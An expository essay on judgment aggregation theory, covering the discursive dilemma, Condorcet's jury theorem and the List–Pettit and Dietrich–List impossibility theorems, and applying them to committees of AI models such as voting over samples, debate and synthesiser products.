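# Judgment aggregation, the discursive dilemma and collective rationality in AI ensembles

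## The discursive dilemma and the kinds of AI committee

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no judgments on connected questions into a single set of collective judgments. The subject began in legal scholarship on courts with several judges. Philosophers and economists then extended it to committees, expert panels and political parties. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, include combining inputs from several AI agents among its applications. Its central problem can arise with only three members and three questions, and the usual illustration is a contract dispute.

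Suppose a court of three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Let P stand for "there was a valid contract", Q for "the defendant breached it" and R for "the defendant is liable". Under legal doctrine, R is true if and only if P and Q are both true. All three judges accept this doctrine but read the evidence differently.

| | P: valid contract | Q: breach | R: liable |
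|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's reasoning is valid. Judge 1 thinks both conditions hold and so finds liability, while judges 2 and 3 each think one condition fails and so find none. But if the court votes on each question separately, it will find by two votes to one that a valid contract existed (P), that the defendant broke it (Q), and that the defendant is not liable (not R). Doctrine rules out that combination, and no judge holds it. It arises because judges 1 and 2 form the majority on P, judges 1 and 3 form the majority on Q, and judge 1, the only judge in both majorities, is outvoted on R.

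In the standard terminology, the *agenda* is the set of propositions the court must judge, together with their negations. Here it consists of P, Q, R, not-P, not-Q and not-R. A *judgment set* contains the propositions on the agenda that a judge accepts, so judge 2's is {P, not-Q, not-R}. It is complete if it contains each proposition or its negation, and consistent if everything in it can be true together. Only four judgment sets are both complete and consistent, because a judge can accept or reject each of P and Q, and those two answers determine R. A *profile* lists every member's judgment set, as the judges' three rows in the table do. An *aggregation rule* is a function that assigns a group judgment set to each profile. Majority voting on every proposition is one such rule, and always adopting judge 1's judgment set is another.

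*Collective rationality* is the requirement that the group's judgment set be complete and consistent for every admissible profile. Three judges with four possible judgment sets each can form 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 profiles. Majority voting on each proposition produces a contradiction in exactly six of them, which are the six ways of assigning the table's three judgment sets to the three judges. Majority voting therefore fails the requirement, however rarely those six profiles occur in practice.

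Authors define consistency slightly differently. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call a set consistent if it does not contain both a proposition and its negation. They add a separate condition, deductive closure, which requires a set to contain everything on the agenda that follows from the propositions already in it. By these definitions, the court's set is consistent but fails closure, because P and Q together entail R and R is missing. Adding R would make the set inconsistent, because it already contains not-R.

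The dilemma can also arise when members disagree about the link between the questions. Dietrich and List imagine three experts who judge whether greenhouse gases will exceed a certain concentration in 2050, whether the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free if they do, and whether the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free. The first expert accepts all three propositions. The second accepts the claim about greenhouse gases but doubts the conditional, the third accepts the conditional but doubts the claim about greenhouse gases, and both reject the claim that the ocean will be ice-free. A majority therefore accepts each of the first two propositions, but a majority rejects the third, which follows from them.

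The problem also arises when the judgments are numbers rather than yes-or-no answers. In Dietrich and List's other example, three economists forecast a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, and each economist's GDP figure is the product of the other two. The median forecasts are 106 thousand euros and 26 million workers, which multiply to 2,756 billion euros, but the median GDP forecast is 2,900 billion. With averages instead of medians, the gap is about 74 billion euros.

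### From the doctrinal paradox to the discursive dilemma

The American legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (1986) complained that theories of how judges should decide cases ignored that appeals courts decide in groups. *The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993) is the source of the contract case. Kornhauser and Sager noticed that judges can either vote on each issue and apply legal doctrine to the results, or vote directly on the outcome. In the contract case, the defendant is liable under the first method but not the second. They named this divergence the doctrinal paradox. For a court that runs into it, they proposed a "metavote", in which the judges discuss questions such as whether the issues are independent and how serious the consequences are, and then vote on which voting method to use.

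In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2001) extended the doctrinal paradox beyond courts and renamed it. He preferred "discursive" because the problem can arise in any group that bases its judgments on reasons, even without legal doctrine. He preferred "dilemma" because the group faces a hard choice, not a paradox in the strict sense. It can let a majority settle each question, which keeps its judgments close to its members' views but risks contradiction, or it can insist on consistency and sometimes overrule a majority of its members. The overruled majority can be on a premise instead of the conclusion. For example, a court could keep its verdict of no liability and reverse its finding on the contract or on the breach.

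List and Pettit give a starker example than the contract case. The employees of a company they own must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three employees doubts a different premise, so every premise is accepted by two votes to one, but all three employees vote against the sacrifice. Here even a unanimous judgment conflicts with the reasons the group accepts.

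The pattern also arises when a conclusion needs only one of several reasons. In Pettit's example, three employees consider a clocking-in system, and all agree that it is worthwhile if it would either raise productivity or reassure people that their colleagues are doing their share. One employee believes only that it would raise productivity, another believes only that it would reassure people, and the third believes neither. A majority therefore wants the system, although a majority rejects each reason for it.

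A sceptic can object that real groups seldom agree on which premises bear on a decision, so there is usually nothing for the verdict to contradict. Pettit accepts this for large electorates, but not for groups that an outside authority has told to decide on stated criteria, such as promotions committees and prize juries, or for groups that want common grounds for what they do, such as a party writing its programme. His most general argument is that any group that pursues a purpose builds up a record of judgments that constrain later ones, so its judgments can conflict even if its members never agreed on any premises. In List and Pettit's example, a party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending, and in September it must decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. Each member may have a coherent budget in mind while the three majority decisions add up to an impossible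 one.

Kornhauser and Sager later questioned which groups ought to care about the dilemma. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) describes three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia thinks the bistro has better food and votes for it. Lisa thinks the ribs are better and votes for those. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but cares only about distance, so she votes for the bistro, which is round the corner. If the friends voted on reasons, they would first choose food quality as the test, then judge the ribs better, and so end up at the rib restaurant. But two of the three want to eat at the bistro, and the group should plainly go there.

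This example relies on a distinction between preferences, on which each person has the final say, and judgments, which are right or wrong by a standard outside the person who makes them. The distinction limits where the dilemma applies, but the dilemma still applies to judgments. Whether a contract was valid, whether software has a security flaw and whether a tumour is malignant are all matters of judgment, and a group that contradicts itself on such questions has got at least one of them wrong.

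The contract case shows that one rule, majority voting on each proposition, can fail. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that every rule sharing a few of its features must also fail in some cases. Their proof shifted the field toward impossibility theorems, which make up most later work. Pettit and others later asked whether a group that enforces consistency on itself thereby acquires a mind of its own.

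### Condorcet's jury theorem

Given such cases, one may wonder why groups should vote at all. The best-known answer is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a single yes-or-no question with a correct answer. As Dietrich and Spiekermann set it out in *Jury theorems*, it rests on a premise of independence and a premise of competence: the members' chances of voting correctly are independent of one another, and each member is right with the same probability p, which is greater than one half. For an odd number n of members, the probability that the majority is right is

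M(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly k members are right, and the sum runs over every k large enough to be a majority.

If three members are each right with probability 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.784, which is better than any member alone. This probability rises to 0.837 with five members and 0.922 with eleven, and it approaches 1 as the group grows. The effect reverses when each member's probability of being right is below one half. If three members are each right with probability 0.4, the majority is right with probability 0.352, and adding more such members lowers that probability further.

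Condorcet's conclusions that larger groups do better and that very large ones are practically infallible are both disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, some later theorems imply that the best group size is finite and possibly small, and others imply that even enormous groups remain fallible. The independence premise causes the most trouble for AI models, since models that share training data tend to make the same mistakes.

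Dietrich and List prove that the theorem extends to any number of connected issues. If the members are independent, equally reliable, and competent on every issue, then the median judgment on each issue (the majority judgment, for yes-or-no questions) becomes more accurate on all of them as the group grows. Contradictions then disappear because the group's judgments approach the truth, which is consistent. Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic.

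The contract case shows how easily judges can fail to be competent on every issue. Suppose that P and Q are both true, and that each judge is right about each of them with probability 0.7, independently. A judge accepts R only if he or she accepts both P and Q, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. So judges who are quite reliable on the contract and on the breach do slightly worse than a coin flip on liability. By Condorcet's own reasoning, as the number of judges grows, the majorities for P and for Q become practically certain, and so, more slowly, does the majority against R. A larger court in this example is therefore more likely to reach inconsistent judgments.

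### Five kinds of AI committee

An AI committee, in the broad sense, is any arrangement that combines the outputs of several model runs into one verdict. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. To apply judgment aggregation theory to a committee, one has to identify its members and its aggregation rule, which are not always obvious.

The risk of inconsistency also depends on what the committee has to decide. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) covers research from 2023 to February 2025 and finds that most of these papers test whether the system's one final answer to a benchmark task matches the reference answer. Such a test would not detect a conflict between the committee's verdict and the majority view on the steps behind it. A committee that only ever answers one yes-or-no question has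 an agenda of one proposition and its negation, and majority voting among an odd number of members cannot make it inconsistent. The committees at risk resemble Pettit's groups. A panel of models that marks an essay against a rubric, or screens loan applications under a written policy, has to decide on stated criteria, and a committee that writes a report of twenty related findings has to endorse all of them together.

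**Repeated samples with a vote.** A language model usually picks each next word partly at random, so if someone asks it the same question twenty times, its chains of reasoning will not always end in the same answer. The self-consistency method counts the final answers and returns the most common one. Each run of the model is a member of the committee, and the rule is a plurality vote, which works like a majority vote but allows for more than two answers. The vote ignores the reasoning that leads to each answer. If twenty runs considered the contract case, each would form a view about the contract and about the breach, but the committee would count only the views about liability, as a court does when it votes on the outcome. If a user then asks for the committee's reasons, they may come from one run on the winning side or from a new vote on the premises, which may well support the opposite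 verdict.

**Panels of different models.** Each member is a separate model, often from a different company. According to Tillmann, in some papers mixing model families is the main source of the improvement over a single model, though he adds that the members of a mixed group can be badly matched in ability. The aggregation rule may be a vote, as with repeated samples, or a person's decision. Microsoft's Copilot research tool, for example, has a feature called Model Council, available through an early-access programme. It sends one question to a GPT agent and a Claude agent at the same time, keeps both full reports, and adds a summary of where they agree, where they diverge and what each contributes. The user then in effect acts as the aggregation rule by choosing one report or combining the two. Until then the group has no judgment on the disputed points, and two members who disagree cannot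 form a majority.

**Multi-agent debate.** In a debate, the models read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Researchers often draw such a system as a graph, where an arrow from one model to another means that the second can read the first's output. Tillmann finds that most systems reach a decision by majority vote, by the ruling of a judge model, or by consensus, meaning that no model still objects to the proposed answer. Almost all of them also stop after a fixed number of rounds to avoid endless loops. The members are the debating models, and the rule is whatever procedure turns their final positions into one answer. Debate differs from the other kinds of committee because it changes the profile before the rule is applied. If the three judges talked first, judge 2 might change position on the breach, and the contradiction would disappear without any change in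 the voting rule. A debate could equally lead judges who agreed into the pattern shown in the table.

Tillmann connects these procedures with social choice theory through Arrow's 1950 theorem on combining preference rankings. He treats each model's answer as a preference and infers that no optimal decision procedure exists. The analogy is loose, because a model's answer to a mathematics problem is a judgment, which is right or wrong whatever the model "prefers". Arrow's theorem also does not apply to a single yes-or-no question, since it requires at least three options, and Condorcet's theorem gives a reason to go with the majority there. List and Pettit distinguish aggregating judgments from aggregating preference orderings because the difficulty with judgments comes from a different source, the logical connections between questions. A designer of AI committees should look for those connections.

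A **pipeline** splits a task into parts and gives each part to a different agent. Tillmann's review covers software projects in which models play the chief executive, the programmer, the reviewer and the tester. It also describes a system in which separate groups of models discuss separate topics, and a "secretary" model then merges the results. In the contract case, one agent might decide whether the contract was valid and another whether the defendant breached it, and a line of ordinary code would return "liable" if both said yes. The aggregation rule is the way the pipeline combines the agents' outputs. The agents fit the theory less well, because a full member judges every question on the agenda and these agents judge only their own part. There is therefore no complete profile of judgments, and no way to tell whether the agents would have agreed with the verdict. The verdict always conforms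 to the legal doctrine because the doctrine is written into the code.

**A synthesiser over several models.** A further model reads the members' outputs and writes the committee's answer. Perplexity, an AI search company, launched such a product in February 2026, also under the name Model Council. According to the launch listing, Product Hunt's *Model Council in Perplexity*, it runs a query on three models at once, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus given as examples, and a synthesiser then merges the results and points out where they agree and conflict. CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem* presents it as a way to spare users from switching between models and comparing the answers themselves. The listing advertises a "higher-confidence answer" but gives no measurement of whether the merged answer warrants more confidence.

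The members whose answers a synthesiser combines can all be roles played by one model. Duke University's *Using an AI Council to Improve Reasoning, Verification and Decision Making* (2026) describes a council that can be as simple as one structured prompt, with roles such as a sceptic, a citation checker and a final synthesiser. According to the guide, a council improves the process around an answer but cannot force a model to produce a true one.

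A synthesiser fits Dietrich and List's definition of an aggregation rule, though awkwardly. They define a rule as a function from the members' inputs to a group output, and they allow the mechanism to be informal, as when a herd settles on a direction of travel. But a synthesiser may give different answers to the same three reports on different occasions, so the rule is partly random. Nobody has written the rule down either, so nobody can check in advance whether it treats the members equally or whether its output is always consistent. Given the three judges' opinions, a synthesiser might follow the doctrine and find the defendant liable. It might count the verdicts and find the defendant not liable, report that the court is split, or reach a view of the contract that none of the judges expressed. It might also list the three majority findings in fluent prose without resolving the contradiction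 between them.

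## Impossibility theorems for combining judgments

List and Pettit's theorem still applies if the court in the contract case requires more than a bare majority for each finding. Later authors extended the theorem to weighted votes, such as giving the most experienced judge extra votes. They also worked out which agendas cause the problem, so a designer of an AI committee can tell in advance which fixes are worth trying.

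### List and Pettit's theorem

Take a group of two or more members whose agenda contains two separate propositions, P and Q, their conjunction (P and Q), and the negations of all three. The conjunction replaces the liability question of the contract case, with the legal doctrine built into its meaning. On this agenda, no aggregation rule satisfies all four of these conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule gives a result for every profile of complete, consistent and deductively closed judgment sets.
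- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if the members exchange judgment sets with one another.
- *Systematicity*: whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on which members accept it, and in the same way for every proposition.
- *Collective rationality*: the group's judgment set is always complete, consistent and deductively closed.

Majority voting satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity. So do rules that require two-thirds or unanimous support, and a rule that accepts whatever a minority accepts. Each of these rules must therefore violate collective rationality in some profile, though a unanimity rule does so by leaving questions undecided rather than by producing contradictory judgments.

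The profile from the contract case is enough to prove the theorem for three members. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that the group's acceptance of a proposition can depend only on how many members accept it. In that profile, P, Q and not-(P and Q) are each accepted by two members. If two supporters are enough, the group accepts all three propositions, which is a contradiction. If two are not enough, the group accepts none of them, so completeness forces it to accept not-P, not-Q and (P and Q), which is also a contradiction.

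List and Pettit extend the proof to groups of any size. For odd-sized groups, they add pairs of members in which one accepts P, Q and (P and Q) and the other rejects all three. Each pair gives every proposition on the agenda one more supporter, so P, Q and not-(P and Q) still have equal support and the same argument applies. For even-sized groups, they choose a profile in which half the members accept (P and Q) and half reject it. The group must treat equally supported propositions alike, so a complete group judgment set must contain both (P and Q) and its negation.

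The theorem shows that every such rule fails on at least one profile, but not that such profiles are common. It also assumes that every member is perfectly rational, which List and Pettit concede is rare in practice. A language model, for example, can accept P and Q in one paragraph and deny their conjunction in the next. Allowing incoherent members doesn't weaken the result, because the rule must still handle the coherent profiles on which it fails.

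### Minimal inconsistent sets and safe agendas

Some agendas never cause this problem. To identify them, one looks for *minimal inconsistent sets*, which are sets of propositions that cannot all be true together but become consistent when any one is removed. The set {P, Q, not-(P and Q)} is an example with three propositions, and {P, not-P} is one with two.

Majority voting can produce a contradiction only among three or more propositions. Any two majorities of the same group overlap, so if majorities accepted both propositions in an inconsistent pair, at least one member would have to accept both, which no consistent member would do. Three majorities need not have a member in common, and in the contract case they have none. Majority voting among an odd number of members is therefore safe on any agenda whose minimal inconsistent sets each contain at most two propositions.

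Suppose a panel of models decides whether an essay deserves at least a pass, at least a merit, and a distinction. The panel can be inconsistent only by awarding a higher grade while denying a lower one. That conflict involves just two propositions, so majority voting is safe. If the panel instead decides whether the argument is sound, whether the evidence is sufficient, and whether the essay passes, where passing requires both, majority voting can produce an inconsistent result, as it did for the court. Consistency also depends on whether the members vote on the rule that connects the questions. If they all take it as given that P implies Q, the minimal inconsistent set is {P, not-Q} and majority voting is safe. If they also vote on the implication, as the climate experts did, the minimal inconsistent set has three propositions and majority voting can again produce an inconsistent result.

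Even on agendas with larger sets, a rule can sometimes meet all of List and Pettit's conditions. For example, a panel might judge whether essay A passes, whether essay B passes, and whether the two essays get the same result. Every consistent member accepts either all three propositions or exactly one of them. If the panel has an odd number of members and accepts a proposition whenever an odd number of them accept it, the panel will also accept either all three or exactly one, so it is always consistent. Dietrich and List (2005) describe this kind of rule in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*. A real panel is unlikely to use it, since a panel of three would accept a proposition with one supporter and reject a proposition with two.

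Dietrich and List call an agenda *minimally connected* if it rules out both of these escapes. Such an agenda has a minimal inconsistent set of at least three propositions, and it has a minimal inconsistent set that becomes consistent when one negates an even number of its propositions. In the court's agenda, {P, Q, not-(P and Q)} meets both conditions. It has three propositions, and negating P and Q gives {not-P, not-Q, not-(P and Q)}, which is consistent because both claims can be false. The essay agenda fails the second condition.

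### Giving some members more weight

Dropping only the anonymity condition gains a designer almost nothing, although it looks like the easiest condition to drop. Models have no claim to an equal say, and one of them may be far more reliable than the rest.

The contract profile again shows why. A set of judges *wins* if the group accepts a proposition whenever exactly those judges accept it. By systematicity, the same sets win on every proposition. Judges 1 and 2 accept P, judges 1 and 3 accept Q, and only judge 1 accepts (P and Q). If both pairs win, the group accepts P and Q, so it must also accept their conjunction, which means judge 1 wins alone. If either pair does not win, completeness requires the group to side with the remaining judge, who then wins alone. In either case, one judge can outvote the other two.

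There cannot be two such judges. If judge 1 alone could make the group accept P and judge 2 alone could make it accept Q, the group would have to accept (P and Q) when only judge 1 accepted P and only judge 2 accepted Q, even though no judge accepted the conjunction. By systematicity, the group would then accept any proposition that all the judges reject. But if all three accepted P and rejected Q, the group would accept not-P, Q and (P and Q), which is a contradiction. Exactly one judge therefore has this power, and the group's judgment set always matches that judge's. Such a judge is called a *dictator*.

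Dietrich and List prove that the same holds for groups of any size on every minimally connected agenda, except that on some agendas the rule can also be an inverse dictatorship. In an inverse dictatorship, the group accepts the negation of everything one particular member accepts.

This result rules out weighted voting as a solution. If three models have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, any two of them outvote the third, so the outcome is the same as under simple majority voting. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the committee always adopts the first model's judgments. For any number of members, a weighting that lets more than one member affect the outcome will produce inconsistent judgments in some cases on such an agenda.

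### Treating some propositions differently

Critics of the original theorem have focused on systematicity. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, divides it into two parts. *Independence* requires the group's judgment on a proposition to depend only on the members' judgments on that proposition. *Neutrality* requires this dependence to be the same for every proposition. Neutrality is harder to defend, since a group may have good reason to require more support from its members for some claims than for others.

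On the court's agenda, giving up neutrality does make consistent results possible. Suppose the court accepts P only if all three judges accept it, accepts its negation if even one dissents, and treats Q and (P and Q) the same way. All the judges accept the conjunction exactly when they all accept both P and Q, so the results can never conflict. This rule treats the judges equally, decides each proposition separately and follows unanimous votes. In the contract case, the court would find no valid contract, no breach and no liability.

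An AI committee could use the same rule to approve software for release, certifying each part, and the whole, only if every model agreed. However, one mistaken model can then block a sound release, and each added model increases this risk.

This escape disappears on more richly connected agendas. Suppose that a panel of models compares three drafts, X, Y and Z, in pairs. Assume independence and the *unanimity principle*, by which the group accepts whatever all its members accept. Suppose also that the group accepts "X is better than Y" whenever a certain set of models supports it and the rest oppose it. Consider a profile in which the models in the set rank the drafts X, Y, Z, and the rest rank them Y, Z, X. The group accepts that X beats Y because the set supports it, and that Y beats Z because every model ranks Y above Z. It must then accept that X beats Z, although only the models in the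 set rank X above Z. By independence, the group accepts "X is better than Z" whenever those models alone support it.

Repeating the argument shows that the same set of models is also enough to get "Y is better than Z" accepted, and then "Y is better than X", the reverse of the original judgment. The sets of models that can settle one comparison can therefore settle every comparison. So the other conditions imply systematicity, which the designer had given up, and hence dictatorship.

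Dietrich and List call an agenda *path-connected* if such a chain leads from every proposition on it to every other, ignoring propositions that are always true or always false. Their main theorem is that when an agenda is both minimally connected and path-connected, only dictatorships satisfy universal domain, collective rationality, independence and the unanimity principle. Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties is a special case. The analogy with Arrow therefore suits committees that rank several answers by pairwise comparison, although it fits poorly when a committee votes on one answer.

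The climate experts' agenda, by contrast, is minimally connected but not path-connected. Majority voting can produce inconsistent judgments on it, but the dictatorship theorem does not apply.

Nehring and Puppe had earlier proved a dictatorship theorem from a condition much like path-connectedness, but they also assumed monotonicity, which means that extra support for an accepted proposition never makes the group drop it. Monotonicity excludes the odd-number rule for the two essays, so only dictatorships remain on that agenda too. *Abstract Arrowian aggregation* (Nehring and Puppe, 2010) characterises the problems that admit monotone rules which are non-dictatorial, anonymous or neutral.

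Dokow and Holzman (2010) do not assume monotonicity. They give two conditions on an agenda, one taken from Nehring and Puppe, that are jointly necessary and sufficient for dictatorship. Dietrich and List note that these match their own two conditions when the group has three or more members. Because both conditions are necessary, an agenda that fails either one allows some non-dictatorial rule, although that rule may be as strange as the odd-number rule.

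Filmus's *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (2025) extends Dokow and Holzman's results to rules that need not follow a unanimous vote. He applies the extended results to constraints that depend only on how many propositions are true, such as "exactly one of these suspects is guilty". He also provides a version of the main proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

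Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, prove a dictatorship theorem for agendas made up entirely of modal judgments, such as that something must be so or may be so. They need only one underlying proposition, P, and repeated use of "necessarily". Asking members for these more cautious judgments therefore doesn't guarantee an escape from the impossibility results.

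In a small instance of Nagai and Ono's construction, four possible situations form a ring, and each judgment amounts to the claim that P holds in two neighbouring situations. Anyone who accepts the claim for situations 1 and 2, and also for 3 and 4, must accept it for 2 and 3, so the three judgments are connected just as P, Q and their conjunction are. Nagai and Ono show that any rule that follows unanimous votes and treats acceptance and rejection symmetrically must be a dictatorship. The result covers particular arrangements of possible situations, so it does not apply to every committee that hedges, but it does show that hedging alone is not enough to avoid the impossibility.

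### Judgments with many possible values

In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List prove an impossibility theorem that covers both yes-or-no questions and estimates of quantities, which many committees make. The economists' individual forecasts show why their medians conflict.

| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 thousand | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
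| Expert 2 | 87 thousand | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,900 billion |

Expert 3 gave the median figures for both productivity and employment, and expert 3's GDP figure is their product. The median GDP figure comes from expert 1 and differs from that product, so any two of the three medians could be true together, but not all three. They are the numerical counterpart of a minimal inconsistent set of three propositions.

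The theorem applies to every problem that has such a set of three or more values, including most cases where one quantity depends on two others. For these problems, no aggregation rule satisfies all six of the following conditions:

- *Universality*: the rule accepts every profile of consistent evaluations.
- *Collective rationality*: the group's evaluation is consistent.
- *Anonymity*: the rule treats the members equally.
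- *Pairwise neutrality*: if the group splits into two camps, each behind its own complete set of answers, and one camp prevails, that camp would also have prevailed if the two had swapped answers.
- *Issuewise independence*: the group's value for each issue depends only on the members' values for that issue.
- *Reinforcement monotonicity*: if a member switches to the group's own evaluation, the group's evaluation does not change.

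The median satisfies every condition except collective rationality. Averaging fails collective rationality in the GDP case and also violates reinforcement monotonicity. If two members answer 10 and two answer 20, the average is 15, but if one member switches from 10 to the group's answer of 15, the average rises to 16.25. A rule that adopts the complete set of answers most members submitted is always consistent, but it violates issuewise independence because a change in one member's employment forecast can alter the group's GDP figure.

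Dietrich and List consider universality, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality hard to give up, but the other two conditions open to dispute. They ask why a group's GDP forecast should ignore its members' views on productivity and employment, which are plainly relevant.

Giving up reinforcement monotonicity is enough in the common case where the quantities are connected only by addition or subtraction. For example, profit equals revenue minus costs, so the average profit forecast always equals the average revenue forecast minus the average cost forecast. A committee of models can therefore average its members' budgets without contradiction. It generally cannot do the same with forecasts of prices, quantities and revenues, because revenue is price multiplied by quantity.

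### Which conditions an AI committee can give up

A court and an AI committee face the same theorems, but the designer of the committee has more freedom in choosing what to sacrifice.

List and Pettit call universal domain "scarcely contestable", and a court cannot replace its judges just because their opinions combine inconsistently. The designer of an AI ensemble, however, can choose which models sit on the committee, run them again, or have a program check each profile before the committee answers. With three members and the court's agenda, majority voting would pass that check in 58 of the 64 possible profiles. Deciding what to do in the other six is harder. Running the models again until the contradiction disappears will produce a consistent answer, but it discards the evidence that the case was close.

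Choosing members that give similar judgments also shrinks the domain. In the extreme case, all members are copies of one model, given the same prompt with randomness turned off. They always agree, so any rule that follows a unanimous vote is consistent. But twenty such copies are no more accurate than one, because the benefit Condorcet described depends on members making different mistakes.

Anonymity protects judges and litigants, who could fairly object if one judge's opinion settled every case. Models don't need this protection. Repeated runs of the same model are interchangeable, so making one run a dictator amounts to asking the model once. Among different models, a dictatorship means relying on one and ignoring the others, which is sensible if that model is much better than the rest, but then the designer doesn't need a committee.

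List and Pettit describe a milder arrangement, in which an authority decides only when the members' votes conflict, and the members can appeal. They compare it with a company whose directors settle most matters but can face a shareholder revolt. In an AI committee, the authority could be a stronger model or a person. The arrangement violates anonymity and also systematicity, because the authority's power over one question depends on how the members voted on the others.

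Courts give up systematicity whenever they vote on the issues and derive the outcome. A designer can do the same in a line of code if it is clear which questions are the premises. List and Pettit warn that this is often unclear, because one person's conclusion may be another's premise. A committee reviewing software might use its findings on each component to infer that the whole program is safe. It could also test the whole program and, if the test fails, infer that a component is faulty.

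The main argument for independence is that it protects against members who misreport their judgments to get their way. If the models on a committee have no incentive to misreport, the designer has less reason to impose independence, which means ignoring relevant information. A synthesiser normally violates independence because it reads all the members' answers before writing.

In the comments on the forum post *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus*, one participant argues that a sufficiently capable AI should gather the evidence behind people's beliefs, remove anything it has counted twice and draw its own conclusion, rather than count votes. For example, suppose two people each see a different one of two coin tosses, and the question is whether both coins landed heads. Combining what they saw answers the question. If both coins did land heads, a vote might well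 give the wrong answer, since neither person has seen enough to say yes. Another participant objects that this approach works only if everyone agrees on the possible hypotheses and on how the evidence bears on them.

Both points apply to a synthesiser. It can detect that judges 2 and 3 reject liability for incompatible reasons, which a vote count would not show, but it must still decide whose reading of the evidence is right.

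Courts and committees of models differ most over completeness. A court has to rule for one side or the other, whereas a committee of models can often leave a question open and pass it to a person. The theorems also limit what abstaining can achieve. Dokow and Holzman, in *Aggregation of binary evaluations with abstentions*, prove that if abstentions are possible, the agendas that previously led to dictatorship lead to *oligarchy*, in which a fixed subgroup decides and the group takes a position only where the whole subgroup agrees. If the rule must also treat all members equally, that subgroup has to be the entire committee, and every member has a veto. If each of twenty members accepts a certain true proposition with probability 0.9, independently of the others, they will all accept it only about 12 per cent of the time. List and Pettit warn that a group which acts only on such wide agreement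 could usually get nothing done.

The remaining options are to tolerate contradictions, or to accept the majority's findings but not what follows from them. List and Pettit find neither attractive for a group that has to act. A designer might still publish the vote on each question as a survey of the models rather than as one view, leaving the reader to reach the verdict.

| Way out | Condition relaxed | What an AI committee would do | Main cost |
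|---|---|---|---|
| Admit only some profiles | Universal domain | Select the members, or rerun them when their votes conflict | Conceals disagreement or reduces diversity |
| Give one member authority | Anonymity | Adopt one model's judgment set | Loses the benefit of having several members |
| Vote on premises and derive the rest | Systematicity | Compute the conclusion in code | May overrule the majority on the conclusion |
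| Require unanimity for positive findings | Neutrality | Let any model veto approval | One mistaken member can block a finding; works only on some agendas |
| Choose the consistent set closest to the members' judgments | Independence | Compare whole judgment sets | Votes on one question can change the answer to another |
| Average numerical estimates | Reinforcement monotonicity | Take the mean on every issue | Consistent only for certain constraints, such as sums |
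| Leave disputed questions open | Completeness | Pass them to a person | May settle very little |
| Accept contradictory findings | Consistency | Assert every majority finding and all that follows from them | Gives no guidance for action |
| Accept findings without their implications | Deductive closure | Report each vote separately | Leaves the reader to reconcile the results |
| Ask less closely connected questions | None, because the agenda changes | Avoid minimal inconsistent sets of three or more | Some tasks require the connected questions |

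## How often voting over sampled answers produces contradictions

The impossibility theorems prove that contradictory profiles exist, but a designer also needs to know how often they occur. List (2002) built a model to calculate this in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, and published a version in 2005 as *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*. The frequency depends mostly on how reliable the members are, and large groups of moderately reliable members can produce contradictions most often.

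### When every judgment set is equally likely

In the contract case, majority voting produces a contradiction if and only if more than half the members accept P, more than half accept Q, and fewer than half accept both. List first considers members who are equally likely to hold any of the four consistent judgment sets. Three such members can form 64 profiles, six of which produce a contradiction, so the probability is 6/64, or 9.4 per cent. It rises to 21.6 per cent with eleven members and 24.9 per cent with 31, and approaches 25 per cent as the group grows.

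In a large group, the votes on P and on Q behave like two fair coin tosses, so both premises pass one time in four. Only about a quarter of the members accept both premises, so the vote on liability almost always fails, even when both premises pass. The rate of contradiction therefore approaches one in four as the group grows.

Small departures from equal odds can greatly change the limit. Suppose each member accepts both premises with probability 0.3, only P with probability 0.25, only Q with probability 0.25, and neither with probability 0.2. The chance of a contradiction is then 11 per cent with three members, 71 per cent with 101 and over 99 per cent with 1,001. List proves that this chance tends to 1 as the group grows if each member's probability of accepting P is above 0.5, that of accepting Q is above 0.5, and that of accepting both is below 0.5. It tends to 0 if any of these inequalities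 is reversed.

List shows that if voters are even slightly better than chance at being right, contradictions between connected propositions can become almost certain. The same skill makes cyclical majorities, where a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, almost disappear in large groups. Voting paradoxes are thought to be rare in practice largely because of work on these cycles. List also cites a study of a 1990 California referendum in which voters accepted two of three related environmental proposals and rejected the third. Fewer than 6 per cent of the sampled voters supported that combination, so a separate vote on the whole package would presumably have failed.

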